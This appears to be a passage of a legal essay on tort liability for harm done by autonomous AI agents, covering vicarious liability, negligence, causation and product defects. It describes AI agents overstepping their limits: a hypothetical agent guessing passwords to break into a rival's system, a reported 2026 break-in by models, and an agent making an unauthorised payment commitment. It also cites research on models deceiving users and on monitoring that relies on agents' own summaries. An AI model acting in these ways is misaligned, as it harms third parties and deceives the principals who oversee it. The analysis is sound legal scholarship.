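*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by an expert group advising the European Commission, proposes that a business using autonomous technology in a way functionally equivalent to employing a human helper should be liable as it would be for the human. A hospital that is liable for its surgeons would also be liable for a surgical robot that malfunctioned unforeseeably, even if the hospital had taken every precaution. Otherwise a business could reduce its liability by replacing staff with machines.

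This protects the claimant only as far as national law protects the victims of human employees. In Germany, an employer can generally escape tort liability for harm an employee causes by proving that it selected and supervised the employee carefully. A German operator could presumably raise the same defence about its software, which would leave the victim no better off.

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior prefers to compare an AI system with an agent rather than a product, an animal or a person, because an agent always has a principal. That principal, a human or company, would be strictly liable for the harm the system did, however autonomous it became. The analogy is a good argument about who should pay, but it does not by itself explain how a court should decide that software has done something wrong.

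Huberman tries to fill that gap by treating autonomous machines as "pure legal agents", an idea borrowed from Samir Chopra and Laurence White. Such an agent can create legal consequences for whoever deploys it but has no rights or duties of its own. The court would follow the usual three steps, inferring the relationship from the deployment, judging the machine's outward behaviour as if it were a person's, and asking whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the task.

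Huberman accepts that this is a legal fiction and compares it to playing chess against a computer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that the best way to predict a chess program's next move is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, whatever is happening inside it. A court could likewise treat a driverless car as a driver without deciding whether it has a mind. The victim would then not need to pay experts to look for a flaw in the car's algorithms.

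The theory also has to explain why agency normally requires the agent's consent and loyalty. Huberman answers that human agents have interests of their own, which they must agree to set aside. On this view, a machine has no such interests and works only for its deployer, so requiring its consent and loyalty would be redundant.

One difficulty with vicarious liability becomes smaller when the employee is a machine. Some theorists say that the employer and employee form a single composite actor, so the employer is paying for its own wrong. The usual objection is that an employer can reclaim the money from the employee, which would make no sense if they were one actor. Nobody can reclaim money from software, so the objection does not apply. But applying the theory to software brings Huberman close to saying that the operator acted through a tool. Huberman's account remains distinctive because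 the court would look for carelessness in the machine's behaviour, and the operator's own care would be no defence.

Huberman leaves it to policy whether the deployer is the user or the company that supplied the machine. The agent was buying stock for the trader, which makes the trader look like the employer, but the developer built in the tendencies that led to the mistake. This is a large omission, because the theory can establish that somebody owes £10,000 but not whether it is the trader or the developer.

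### Overpaying a supplier

Suppose the trader tells its agent to buy 200 printers as cheaply as possible, expecting to pay about £170 each. The agent agrees to pay a supplier £230 each. The trader is £12,000 worse off, but the agent has not wronged anybody outside the business, so there is no tort for which the trader could be vicariously liable.

The dispute is about whether the contract binds the trader. The supplier would rely on the rules about automated contracts, and would probably win unless it knew or should have known that the price was a mistake. The result is much the same as for the human head of purchasing, except that the trader cannot then claim the £12,000 from its software. It can only claim from the developer, whose terms may exclude liability.

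*Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) discusses a real case of this type, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

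Yao argues that a general request for access should not authorise a five-figure payment, and that the developer may be responsible for letting the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. That seems fair between Heyneman and the developer, but less fair to the other party, who may have had no way of knowing what Heyneman had told his agent. A court could protect a supplier or organiser who reasonably relied on the agreement, and leave the user to try to recover the loss from the developer.

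### Breaking into a rival's system

Suppose the same agent guesses a password, enters a rival's computer system and copies the prices the rival pays, so that it can bargain better. The rival spends £15,000 investigating and repairing the damage.

If a clerk had done this, the rival would have a reasonable case against the trader, because the clerk would have been trying to get the trader cheaper printers, whereas the Morrisons auditor wanted revenge. A court might still decide that hacking is too remote from buying office equipment. Under the European expert group's approach, the trader should have the same liability for the agent as for the clerk.

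Huberman's test is harder to apply. Huberman gives the example of a car that experiments with saving energy and starts its engine in a garage to recharge its battery, and the fumes kill somebody. Huberman thinks this may fall outside the risks of driving, and by that reasoning a break-in may fall outside the risks of purchasing. But the drunk seaman's act had nothing to do with sailing either. In 2021 a court might have thought it bizarre for purchasing software to break into a computer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a court could more easily call intrusion a characteristic risk of giving a capable agent a goal and an internet connection. The scope of an operator's liability would then grow with each incident, including those involving other people's software.

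Yao proposes another limit, based on the old distinction between a detour and a frolic. "Autonomous drift" occurs when an agent changes its intermediate goals or starts unapproved actions without checking with the user. Yao treats this as a frolic, which ends the user's vicarious liability and makes the developer strictly liable for a defective design, because the developer built a system that could abandon the user's plan and had no mechanism to stop it.

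To identify drift, a court would examine the agent's log of instructions and actions, and ask four questions about the harmful step:

- Did a human set an overall objective?
- Does a chain of sub-goals or actions connect that objective to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for example by affecting a third party, without confirmation?

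On the second question, the break-in served the trader's goal, because copying the rival's prices was a way to buy more cheaply. It was therefore an unauthorised means to that goal and not a frolic. An employer is liable for an employee's detour, but Yao compares a user who sets only the goal to the client of an independent contractor, who is not generally liable for the contractor's methods. The trader is therefore not liable unless it controlled or knowingly approved the break-in, whether or not the agent drifted. The classification mostly affects the developer, which is strictly liable for drift but otherwise liable only if it left out appropriate safeguards.

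The comparison with a contractor is doubtful. The *Restatement* treats someone as an employee if the principal has the right to control how they work, even if the principal rarely exercises that right. The trader can usually restrict its agent's permissions, change the agent's instructions mid-task and switch it off, which is more control than most employers have over their staff.

The comparison with a frolic has a different weakness. An employee on a frolic is pursuing their own purposes and remains personally liable, which is part of why it is fair to excuse the employer. Yao's main example is a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm, and that chatbot is not pursuing purposes of its own. Yao may be right that the developer should pay, but the better reason is that the product was unsafe.

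The proposal also depends on reliable logs, which the developer often controls. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective records as evidence against whoever was responsible for keeping them. That would help the rival in this example, which cannot see how either the trader or the developer set up the agent.

### What would count as the software's wrong

If the operator had to pay for every harm its software caused, its liability would be absolute and much wider than an employer's. The court therefore needs a standard of conduct for the software. Huberman would use the ordinary reasonable person standard. Under that standard, a driverless car that misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian has acted negligently only if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign and avoided the collision.

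Huberman cites an example from the legal scholar Ryan Abbott in which a crane drops a steel frame on a passer-by. If a human operator chose the wrong place to drop it, the court asks whether the operator was careless. If the crane itself tipped over, the court looks for a defect in the crane. When a computer operates the crane and chooses the wrong place, existing law treats the accident like the second case. Abbott thinks it is more like the first, because the computer has replaced the operator and made the same kind of mistake.

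For the misdirected printers, a court applying this standard would ask whether a competent clerk would have checked the lot number against the trader's own stock list. If so, the trader would owe £10,000 in negligence. If the labels were so alike that a careful clerk would also have confused them, the negligence claim would fail.

The trader would have to pay for mistakes that no clerk would make, even if its agent made half as many mistakes as a clerk and so made the business safer overall. The trader might object to this, but courts have always decided negligence by looking at the particular incident, so a driver with a clean record is still liable for harm caused by one careless moment.

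A human standard can also be too low. A software agent may be able to check every lot in the warehouse within a second, which no clerk has time to do. The European expert group suggested that once technology outperforms people, courts should compare it with other available technology that the operator could be expected to use. This is sensible, but the victim would then need evidence about how rival systems perform, and much of the saving on experts would disappear.

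The break-in is easy to judge by this standard, because a reasonable buyer would not guess passwords. Torts that require intention are harder, because a standard of care measures how well someone behaved, not what they intended.

Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard sounds like an answer to the same question, but it is a standard for developers. It would require them to make an agent:

- ask for confirmation before high-risk actions
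- show how uncertain its recommendations are
- check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals
- keep tamper-evident logs.

A developer that omitted these features would be at fault itself, so no court would need to decide whether the software had behaved badly.

### Non-delegable duties

English law can sometimes hold the employer or hospital liable without finding that the software committed a wrong. Someone who owes a non-delegable duty can delegate the task but remains liable if the other person, even an independent contractor, does it carelessly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson supervised by a contractor's staff. The UK Supreme Court held that the council would be liable if the staff had been negligent, because the school had taken responsibility for the child and the lesson was part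 of what it had undertaken to provide.

The Taskforce's January 2026 draft covered only vicarious liability. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes the discussion of non-delegable duties in the final Legal Statement as entirely new. The Statement's main example is an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer because, as Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) explains, diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare it has taken on. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that the trust remains responsible for the competent use of AI.

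An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is similar. In *McDermid v Nash Dredging* (1987), a tug captain who worked for a different company set off before a young deckhand had signalled that it was safe, and a rope injured the deckhand. The deckhand's employer had to pay. The employer would presumably still have to pay if software had decided when to start the engine. Mandagere also mentions work on a highway that endangers its users.

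According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce thinks that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable for the harm even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. The position is less clear if nobody was negligent. In *Woodland* the council's liability depended on carelessness by the contractor's staff, and the hospital in the example could similarly be liable for the developer's carelessness. But a tool may miss a tumour even if the developer built and tested it well and the hospital used it properly. A court could say that the patient was entitled to the care of a competent radiologist, who would have seen the tumour, and did not receive it. The hospital would then be liable, but the court would be judging the software by a human standard, much as Huberman proposes.

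The hospital may not have to bear the whole cost. Mills & Reeve report that, in the Taskforce's view, it can seek a contribution from the party at fault under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. A careful developer would owe nothing under that Act, so the hospital would have to rely on its contract.

These duties usually depend on an existing relationship between the parties, so the trader probably owed none to the owner of the printers. The warehouse, however, had agreed to look after the goods. If its own software released them without checking who owned the lot, the owner would have a good argument that the warehouse could not blame the software's supplier.

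### *Mobley v. Workday*

A federal court in California has allowed a claim that a software vendor, rather than its software, was an employer's agent. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

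Workday argued that it was not the employer, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Mobley could proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The federal statutes against job discrimination define an employer to include its agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday a traditional part of hiring, the decision to reject or advance candidates. Lin distinguished this delegation from the use of software that applies an employer's criteria by rote. She rejected Mobley's alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The surviving claim was disparate impact, which concerns practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group and does not require intent.

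In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action open to other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday had told the court that employers using its tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026 a judge ruled that the company must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the California-based company to the laws of every other state and country instead. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

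Unlike software, Workday can be an agent because it is a corporation that can agree to act for an employer, owe duties and pay damages. Lin's ruling also concerns an agent's direct liability, whereas respondeat superior makes a principal pay for its agent's wrong. Mobley's claim relies on statutes that define "employer" to include agents, and ordinary tort law has no equivalent definition.

The case would help the owner of the printers only to a limited extent. If the developer ran the purchasing agent as a service, the owner might argue that the developer acted as the trader's agent. But the owner would still have to prove that the developer had committed a tort, and the developer would reply that nobody at the company chose the lot.

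### Incentives, monitoring and loyalty

One justification for vicarious liability is that it encourages employers to select, train, supervise and discipline their staff. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling an agent, may not work on AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at unprecedented speed and scale.

The trader can offer a clerk a bonus for accuracy and threaten to sack one who guesses passwords, but its software has no wages or career to lose. Gabison and Xian point out that to give an AI agent better incentives, the principal would have to understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds to rewards as people do. A developer can reward good behaviour during training, but a business that only subscribes to the agent usually cannot.

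Software agents are also harder to monitor than human employees. A supervisor who cannot recheck every instruction must rely on summaries, which the agent may also write. Gabison and Xian cite research in which language models flattered their users, created false beliefs or concealed other aims. Human employees can do the same, but employers have more experience of spotting it, and a dishonest employee risks a lawsuit or prison. Enforcement is weaker against software because a court cannot make it pay and the operator gains little by punishing it.

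Loyalty matters most when instructions are incomplete. Kolt imagines a user who tells a software agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months on a retail website, and asks what implicit limits apply. A human agent owes a duty of loyalty and is expected to judge what the principal would want. Huberman thought such duties were redundant for machines because they have no interests of their own. That argument was more persuasive in 2021 than it is now, since the models in research cited by Gabison and Xian did not reliably pursue their users' goals. Even an obedient agent may favour somebody else, for example if its developer takes a commission from certain suppliers.

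Operators have some tools that employers lack. They can test an agent on thousands of simulated orders before giving it a real one, record everything it does and restrict its access completely. So making operators pay would still prevent some harm, mostly by encouraging them to limit what their agents can access. The trader could have blocked its purchasing agent from every system except those of its suppliers, but probably only the developer could have trained it not to guess passwords.

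## Negligence by the people who built, deployed or supervised the software

Before the trader's agent told the carrier to collect the wrong printers, people had made several decisions that led to the mistake. The developer had chosen how to train and test the agent and when to release it. The trader had given it permission to instruct carriers and had decided that nobody would check its instructions. A negligence claim is about one of these earlier decisions, so the claimant does not have to show that anybody chose the printers. Autonomy affects duty, breach, causation and foreseeability in different ways.

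The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no conceptual reason why negligence should not cover AI failures, but its Legal Statement, as quoted in the Law Gazette, says that nobody appears to have applied negligence to such failures yet.

### Who owes a duty

In *Losee*, the makers of the boiler that exploded owed no duty to a neighbour who had not bought it from them. New York's highest court abandoned that approach in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). A motorist who had bought his Buick from a dealer was injured when a defective wheel collapsed, and the court held that Buick owed him a duty to inspect the wheel. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a ginger beer manufacturer could owe a duty to a woman whose friend had bought her the bottle. A software developer can therefore owe a duty to people it has never dealt with.

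According to Herbosch, American law typically requires software developers to make their software reliable and to give users adequate instructions. An operator's duty depends more on its relationship with the victim. Drivers owe a duty to other road users and doctors to their patients, whether or not they use AI. Anyone whose conduct could physically injure somebody also has a general duty to take reasonable care.

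The Taskforce expects a duty of care to be harder to establish the further a company is from the harm. In its example, as summarised by A&O Shearman, a radiologist who uses an AI tool to read scans owes the patient a duty. The tool's developer may owe one too, if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The company that built the underlying general-purpose model probably owes no duty if others put the model to an unforeseeable or poorly tested use.

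The Taskforce also thinks that a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. This could discourage developers from fixing problems. A&O Shearman expect developers to worry more about being liable for leaving a problem alone. That is probably true of products still on sale, but a developer with an old product might decide that abandoning it is safer.

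Courts also restrict the duty according to the kind of loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory's owner recovered £768 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not the £1,767 profit it lost from melts it could not do during the power cut. By that reasoning, a shop may have no claim for lost sales if somebody's AI agent floods its website with requests and takes it offline. The owner of the printers has a better claim because it lost goods.

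### The Hand formula

The best-known test for carelessness comes from an accident in New York Harbor. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge loaded with flour broke loose, struck a tanker and sank. The employee who looked after the barge had been ashore for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether its owner was partly to blame. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is careless if

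B < P × L.

Hand held that the owner should have had somebody on board during working hours.

A precaution seldom removes a risk completely, so its cost should be compared with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million loss, and a $40,000 safeguard would reduce that chance to 0.5%. The safeguard would cut the expected loss from $100,000 to $25,000, a saving of $75,000, so leaving it out is careless. A second $40,000 safeguard that reduced the chance from 0.5% to 0.1% would save only $20,000, so leaving that one out is not careless. Herbosch expects developers to eventually reach the point where another safeguard would cost more than it saves, because each further gain in accuracy tends to need much more data and time than the last.

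Often nobody has the probabilities this calculation needs, but a court can still work out how much a precaution would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. The first safeguard is worth $40,000 if it lowers the chance of the loss by at least 0.8 percentage points. If experts' estimates of the reduction run from 0.1 to 3 points, the expected saving ranges from $5,000 to $150,000, and the formula cannot establish whether the safeguard was worth buying. Cheap precautions are easier to judge. A $500 confirmation prompt is worth having if it lowers the chance by only a hundredth of a point, and every one of those experts would accept that it does. Testing is also a precaution, so a developer may have been careless in not finding out how often its agent fails.

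Without reliable numbers, courts tend to look at industry practice, which is useful evidence but does not settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs then carried reliable radios, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. A developer may therefore be liable even if its competitors released their agents after equally little testing.

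Herbosch points out that even a well-tested system can be hard to judge because no single measure of accuracy suits every use. Two tools might check the same 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour. If the first misses 10 tumours and raises 200 false alarms, it is right about 98% of the time. If the second misses 5 and raises 1,500 false alarms, it is right about 85% of the time. A missed tumour is usually much worse than a false alarm, so the second tool may be the more careful choice despite its lower accuracy, unless doctors get so many false alarms that they start ignoring them.

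Operators have to choose a suitable system and supervise it. Herbosch distinguishes how many outputs the operator checks from how closely it examines the reasons behind them. An expert such as a doctor can assess a tool's conclusion independently, but a layperson may have only the software's explanation. Checking every instruction by hand might cost the trader more than it saved. Automatically comparing each lot number with the trader's stock list would cost very little, so the lack of such a check is probably the owner's best evidence that the trader was careless.

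The standard for professionals is what a reasonable body of the profession would have done. The Taskforce thinks a professional could breach it by using an unsuitable model, failing to check its output, or sometimes not using AI at all. A radiologist who reads a scan without AI and misses a cancer might be negligent if competent colleagues would have used a tool that could have detected it.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

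A defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but need not have been able to foresee exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole in Edinburgh surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The claim succeeded because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

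*Doughty v Turner* (1964) reached the opposite result. A worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid, and shortly afterwards an unforeseeable chemical reaction made the liquid erupt over Doughty. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because it treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash. The two cases are hard to reconcile, since the foreseeable injury in both was a burn. The result depended on how broadly the judges described the accident.

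A claimant could describe almost any harm by software as "harm from a mistake by an AI agent", which everybody foresees. A defendant could describe the break-in at the warehouse as "guessing an employee's password to change an ownership record", which perhaps nobody foresaw. An intermediate description, "unauthorised access to other people's computers", seems fairest because a developer could design precautions against it.

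Herbosch thinks worries about foreseeability are exaggerated, partly because current systems perform specific tasks and so fail in recognisable ways. For example, software that reads scans may misread them, and a driverless car may hit something. This reasoning applies less well to an agent that can use a browser, an email account and other people's software. Herbosch accepts that the argument may weaken as systems become more autonomous, and agents have since become somewhat more autonomous. However, developers also know more now about what agents do.

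The Taskforce treats autonomy as a reason to consider the liability of the people behind the system. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm the AI causes when acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability depends largely on what the AI can do, how autonomous it is, and how much supervision it had or should have had. But courts must still decide how broadly to describe the "kind" of act, the same problem of description as in *Hughes* and *Doughty*.

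### Proving that carelessness made a difference

The claimant must also show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had been careful. This is often difficult with AI, because even a well-made system makes mistakes. Herbosch adds that an operator who should not have relied on AI might have used a human instead, who could have made the same mistake.

In the example of the $40,000 safeguard, four out of 200 similar agents would cause the loss without the safeguard, and one would cause it with the safeguard. If the developer left the safeguard out and a loss occurred, there is a 75% chance that the safeguard would have prevented it. Because that is more likely than not, the claimant can prove causation and recover the full $5 million.

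Now suppose the only available safeguard costs $25,000 and reduces the chance of the loss from 2% to 1.2%. It reduces the expected loss by $40,000, so leaving it out is still careless. But out of 1,000 agents, 20 would cause the loss without it and 12 with it, so there is only a 40% chance that it would have prevented any particular loss. The claimant therefore recovers nothing, and the developer saves $25,000 by leaving the safeguard out.

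*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023) contrasts this all-or-nothing rule with proportional liability, under which a defendant pays according to the probability that it caused the loss. Here the developer would pay 40% of $5 million, or $2 million. Since the loss has a 2% chance of happening, the developer's expected liability would be $40,000. This equals the expected loss that the safeguard prevents, so installing the safeguard would be cheaper. American courts have allowed similar claims for a "loss of chance", but mainly against doctors. Herbosch would extend them to medical AI but acknowledges that people harmed by other kinds of AI would still struggle.

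In some ways, causation should be easier to prove for software than for people. Nobody can rerun a surgeon's operation under the same conditions, but the Taskforce suggests experts could run simulations of the software with different inputs or safeguards. If the agent repeated the printer order 1,000 times with a stock-list check, and the check caught the error 900 times, the owner would have good evidence of causation. Kim points out that current systems give the same output under the same relevant conditions. In practice, reproducing an output requires the same version of the model and a complete record of what it received, including answers from websites that may since have changed. If the trader or developer did not keep such records, the Taskforce thinks a court could draw inferences in the owner's favour.

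English law has two exceptions to the usual test that might help:

- **Material contribution to damage.** In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker inhaled harmful dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. He could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from that source, but it had contributed materially to his disease, and the employer had to pay. Mishcon de Reya report that the Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why this could not apply to AI. It might help someone whose loss built up from the combined faults of a developer, an operator and a data supplier.
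- **Material increase in risk.** In *Fairchild* (2002), a mesothelioma case, the House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk of the disease. Courts have not applied this outside personal injury.

The second exception would help more when nobody can explain an AI system's output, but courts are less likely to extend it than the first. Almost any careless omission in building an AI system increases the risk of errors, so the exception could become the normal rule. The House of Lords allowed it in *Fairchild* because medical science could not identify the fibres responsible. A court may be less sympathetic if causation cannot be proved only because a company did not keep its logs.

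### When the software's own choice breaks the chain

A superseding cause can relieve a defendant of liability even if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. But a later event does not relieve the defendant if it is what the defendant should have guarded against. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy street. A boy threw a stone at the horses, they bolted, and a policeman was injured stopping them. The van's owners had to pay because mischievous children were one of the reasons not to leave horses unattended.

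By the same reasoning, if the trader was careless because the agent might pick the wrong lot, the agent's doing so cannot be a superseding cause. The defence is more plausible if the agent does something unrelated to the trader's carelessness, such as publishing the warehouse's alarm codes while arranging the collection. A stock-list check would have stopped the order before that happened, so the missing check is a factual cause of any burglary that follows. But the check is meant to prevent wrong deliveries. Section 34 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, and a burglary is not one of them. The warehouse would have to show some other carelessness, such as giving the agent access to the codes.

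A developer may blame a careless operator. Herbosch notes that Tesla has used this argument about a driver, but expects it to fail in most AI cases because, under American law, enabling someone else's negligence can itself be negligent. Accepting the argument would also encourage developers to build systems that highlight users' mistakes instead of preventing harm. Courts can divide the blame, as the jury did between Tesla and a driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025).

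The Taskforce thinks that a developer is unlikely to be liable when a criminal deliberately misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. It says it is "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger if it builds a model that the developer knows can cause certain harms, without suitable safeguards. It expects such cases to be rare, particularly for general-purpose models, and compares developers to knife manufacturers.

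A&O Shearman doubt the comparison with knife makers because misuse of an AI model could do far more harm. They cite *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which a shipbroker sold a ship that was likely to go to a breaking yard in Bangladesh with dangerous working practices. The Court of Appeal held it arguable that the broker had created a source of danger and so owed a duty of care. A knife maker also cannot stop a suspicious customer from using the knife after the sale, whereas a developer that runs its model as a service can often see what users are doing and end their access.

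In England, contributory negligence reduces a careless claimant's damages but does not eliminate them. The Taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it has serious hazards another route would avoid. Kim would treat the user's conduct as relevant when the user decides whether to follow the software's advice, but wants built-in safeguards when the software acts automatically. The owner of the printers never used the agent, but its damages might still fall from, say, £10,000 to £7,500 if it had ignored the warehouse's request to replace a misleading label.

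### When the accident is evidence of carelessness

A claimant can sometimes prove carelessness without knowing what went wrong. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a window above Boadle's shop in Liverpool and hit Byrne, who was walking past. No witness could say why it had fallen. Chief Baron Pollock held that barrels do not fall out of warehouses without some negligence, and that Boadle had to show otherwise. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), a case about falling bags of sugar, the court held that the defendant must have controlled the thing that caused the accident, and that the accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen if those in control take proper care.

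The principle seems well suited to opaque software, where the victim can prove the accident and little else, though it is harder to apply when several companies may share control. The developer trained the agent, the trader set its permissions, and a cloud company may have run it. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and California's Supreme Court required all the doctors and nurses involved to explain their conduct. That approach would also suit companies that hold all the logs, but the court relied partly on the special responsibility of medical staff for an unconscious patient.

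The second condition is a bigger problem. Barrels rarely fall on people when their owners are careful, but software agents make mistakes even when their operators are careful. Suppose that agents send one order in 100,000 to the wrong place if their operators are careful and one in 10,000 if they are careless. If 5% of operators are careless and all operators send equally many orders, only about 34% of the mistakes come from careless operators. If 20% are careless, the figure is about 71%. So at the same error rates, a mistake might be good evidence of carelessness in a new industry where many operators are careless, but weak evidence in a mature one where few are.

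Some errors can themselves be evidence of negligence. If a hospital's software prescribes a hundred times the maximum dose of a drug, a court could reasonably infer that somebody failed to install a simple dose limit, even without knowing why the model produced that number.

### Judging the car or its makers

A claimant might avoid having to find a human mistake by alleging that the machine was negligent. Oscar Nilsson did this in a lawsuit that Courthouse News' *Self-Driving Injury* calls possibly the first of its kind. On 7 December 2017, Nilsson was riding a motorcycle in San Francisco behind a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt that General Motors was testing. According to the complaint, the human driver on board told the car to change lanes, Nilsson rode forward into the space it had left, and the car suddenly veered back and knocked him down. He injured his neck and shoulder and had to take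 disability leave.

*Lemberg Law Sues General Motors for Injuries from a Self-Driving Car* (Lemberg, 2018), written by Nilsson's lawyer, quotes the central allegation that GM breached its duty because the car "drove in such a negligent manner" that it entered the next lane without regard for a passing motorcyclist. The complaint placed the duty on GM but described the breach as bad driving by the car. If a court had accepted this argument, Nilsson might not have needed to find a flaw in the software that controlled lane changes.

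GM gave a different account, summarised by Carrier Management (2018). GM said the car had started to move into a gap, abandoned the move when another vehicle slowed down, and was returning to the centre of its lane when Nilsson, who had been riding between two lines of traffic, moved into that lane and brushed against the car. It also said a police report blamed Nilsson for trying to overtake, though his lawyer said the police had not ticketed him. The two sides settled in mid-2018 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether a car can drive negligently.

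*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) proposes making this kind of claim part of the law, but mainly to help manufacturers, who Abbott assumes would otherwise probably be strictly liable. A manufacturer that proved its machine was safer than a reasonable person would be liable only for negligence, and the court would examine what the machine did instead of how people designed it. In Nilsson's case, the question would be whether a careful driver would have moved back with a motorcycle alongside. Abbott hopes the lower liability will encourage companies to replace people with safer machines. Eventually, Abbott would judge people against computers, so somebody who insisted on driving might be negligent for failing to match a machine's reactions.

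Lavy, Munden and colleagues report in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* that Abbott also sat on the expert group the UK drafters consulted. Even so, the drafters consider only whether people and companies were negligent.

Kim prefers to call harm from AI systems "AI-mediated" because words like "autonomous" and "unpredictable" suggest that nobody controls these systems, when control is spread among the people who choose their data, models, tests and uses. If a brick falls on a pedestrian, gravity is one of the causes, but a court can still ask who built the wall. A court that thinks of the software as the actor might overlook the people whose decisions led to the harm.

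The technical part of Kim's argument has aged less well. Kim emphasises that machine-learning systems follow mathematical rules and have no will of their own, and that large language models only generate likely sequences of words. But a system that follows fixed rules can still surprise the people who built it, and an agent's words can be commands to other computers. Neither of Kim's points shows that anybody could have foreseen or prevented a particular harm.

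Kim's legal argument is stronger. Suppose a driverless car performs slightly better than a careful human, and its manufacturer knows about a $40,000 improvement that would prevent $75,000 in expected losses. The manufacturer is negligent under the Hand formula if it doesn't make the improvement, but under Abbott's test it might escape liability for a crash that a careful human would also have had. Herbosch likewise argues that outperforming humans should not remove the incentive to improve.

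Abbott's test has a practical advantage, because a jury can judge driving without understanding machine learning. Courts could get much of this benefit while still looking for a human mistake. If a car does something that no careful driver would do, courts could treat that as evidence of poor design or testing and expect the manufacturer to explain it, as Boadle had to explain the barrel.

### Losses that remain when everyone is careful

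Negligence does not cover every loss that software predictably causes. After the developer installs the $40,000 safeguard, a 0.5% chance of a $5 million loss remains. Preventing it would cost more than the expected loss of $25,000, so the developer is not negligent in leaving it, and whoever suffers the loss receives nothing. The Hand formula determines only which precautions are worthwhile, so it gives no reason why the victim should bear the losses that remain.

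These losses can be numerous even if each is very unlikely. If an agent handles 50 million orders a year and misdirects one in 100,000, about 500 will go to the wrong place. The developer can forecast that number quite well, but not which orders will be affected. If it tested the agent thoroughly and each operator checked whatever was worth checking, all 500 owners could lose their negligence claims.

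The developer expects those mistakes. In other cases, a carefully tested agent does something that nobody had reason to expect, such as the first break-in of its kind. Better records would not help the victim then, because they would only show that everyone had acted reasonably.

Herbosch considers it inefficient to leave these losses with victims who could not have avoided them, and would spread part of the cost through compulsory insurance or public subsidies where AI benefits society as a whole. Strict liability would instead make the developer or operator pay. Without either approach, the printers' owner would have to rely on its own insurance, if its policy covers goods that a warehouse releases by mistake.

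## Defective products and self-driving vehicles

Product liability covers some of the losses that occur even when everyone is careful. It makes a manufacturer pay when a defect in its product injures someone, even if the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution, and whether or not anyone was acting at the time. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Traynor of California's Supreme Court argued that the bottler should pay simply because the bottle was defective. The majority relied on negligence, but most American states later adopted Traynor's view, and European countries introduced a similar rule under a 1985 directive.

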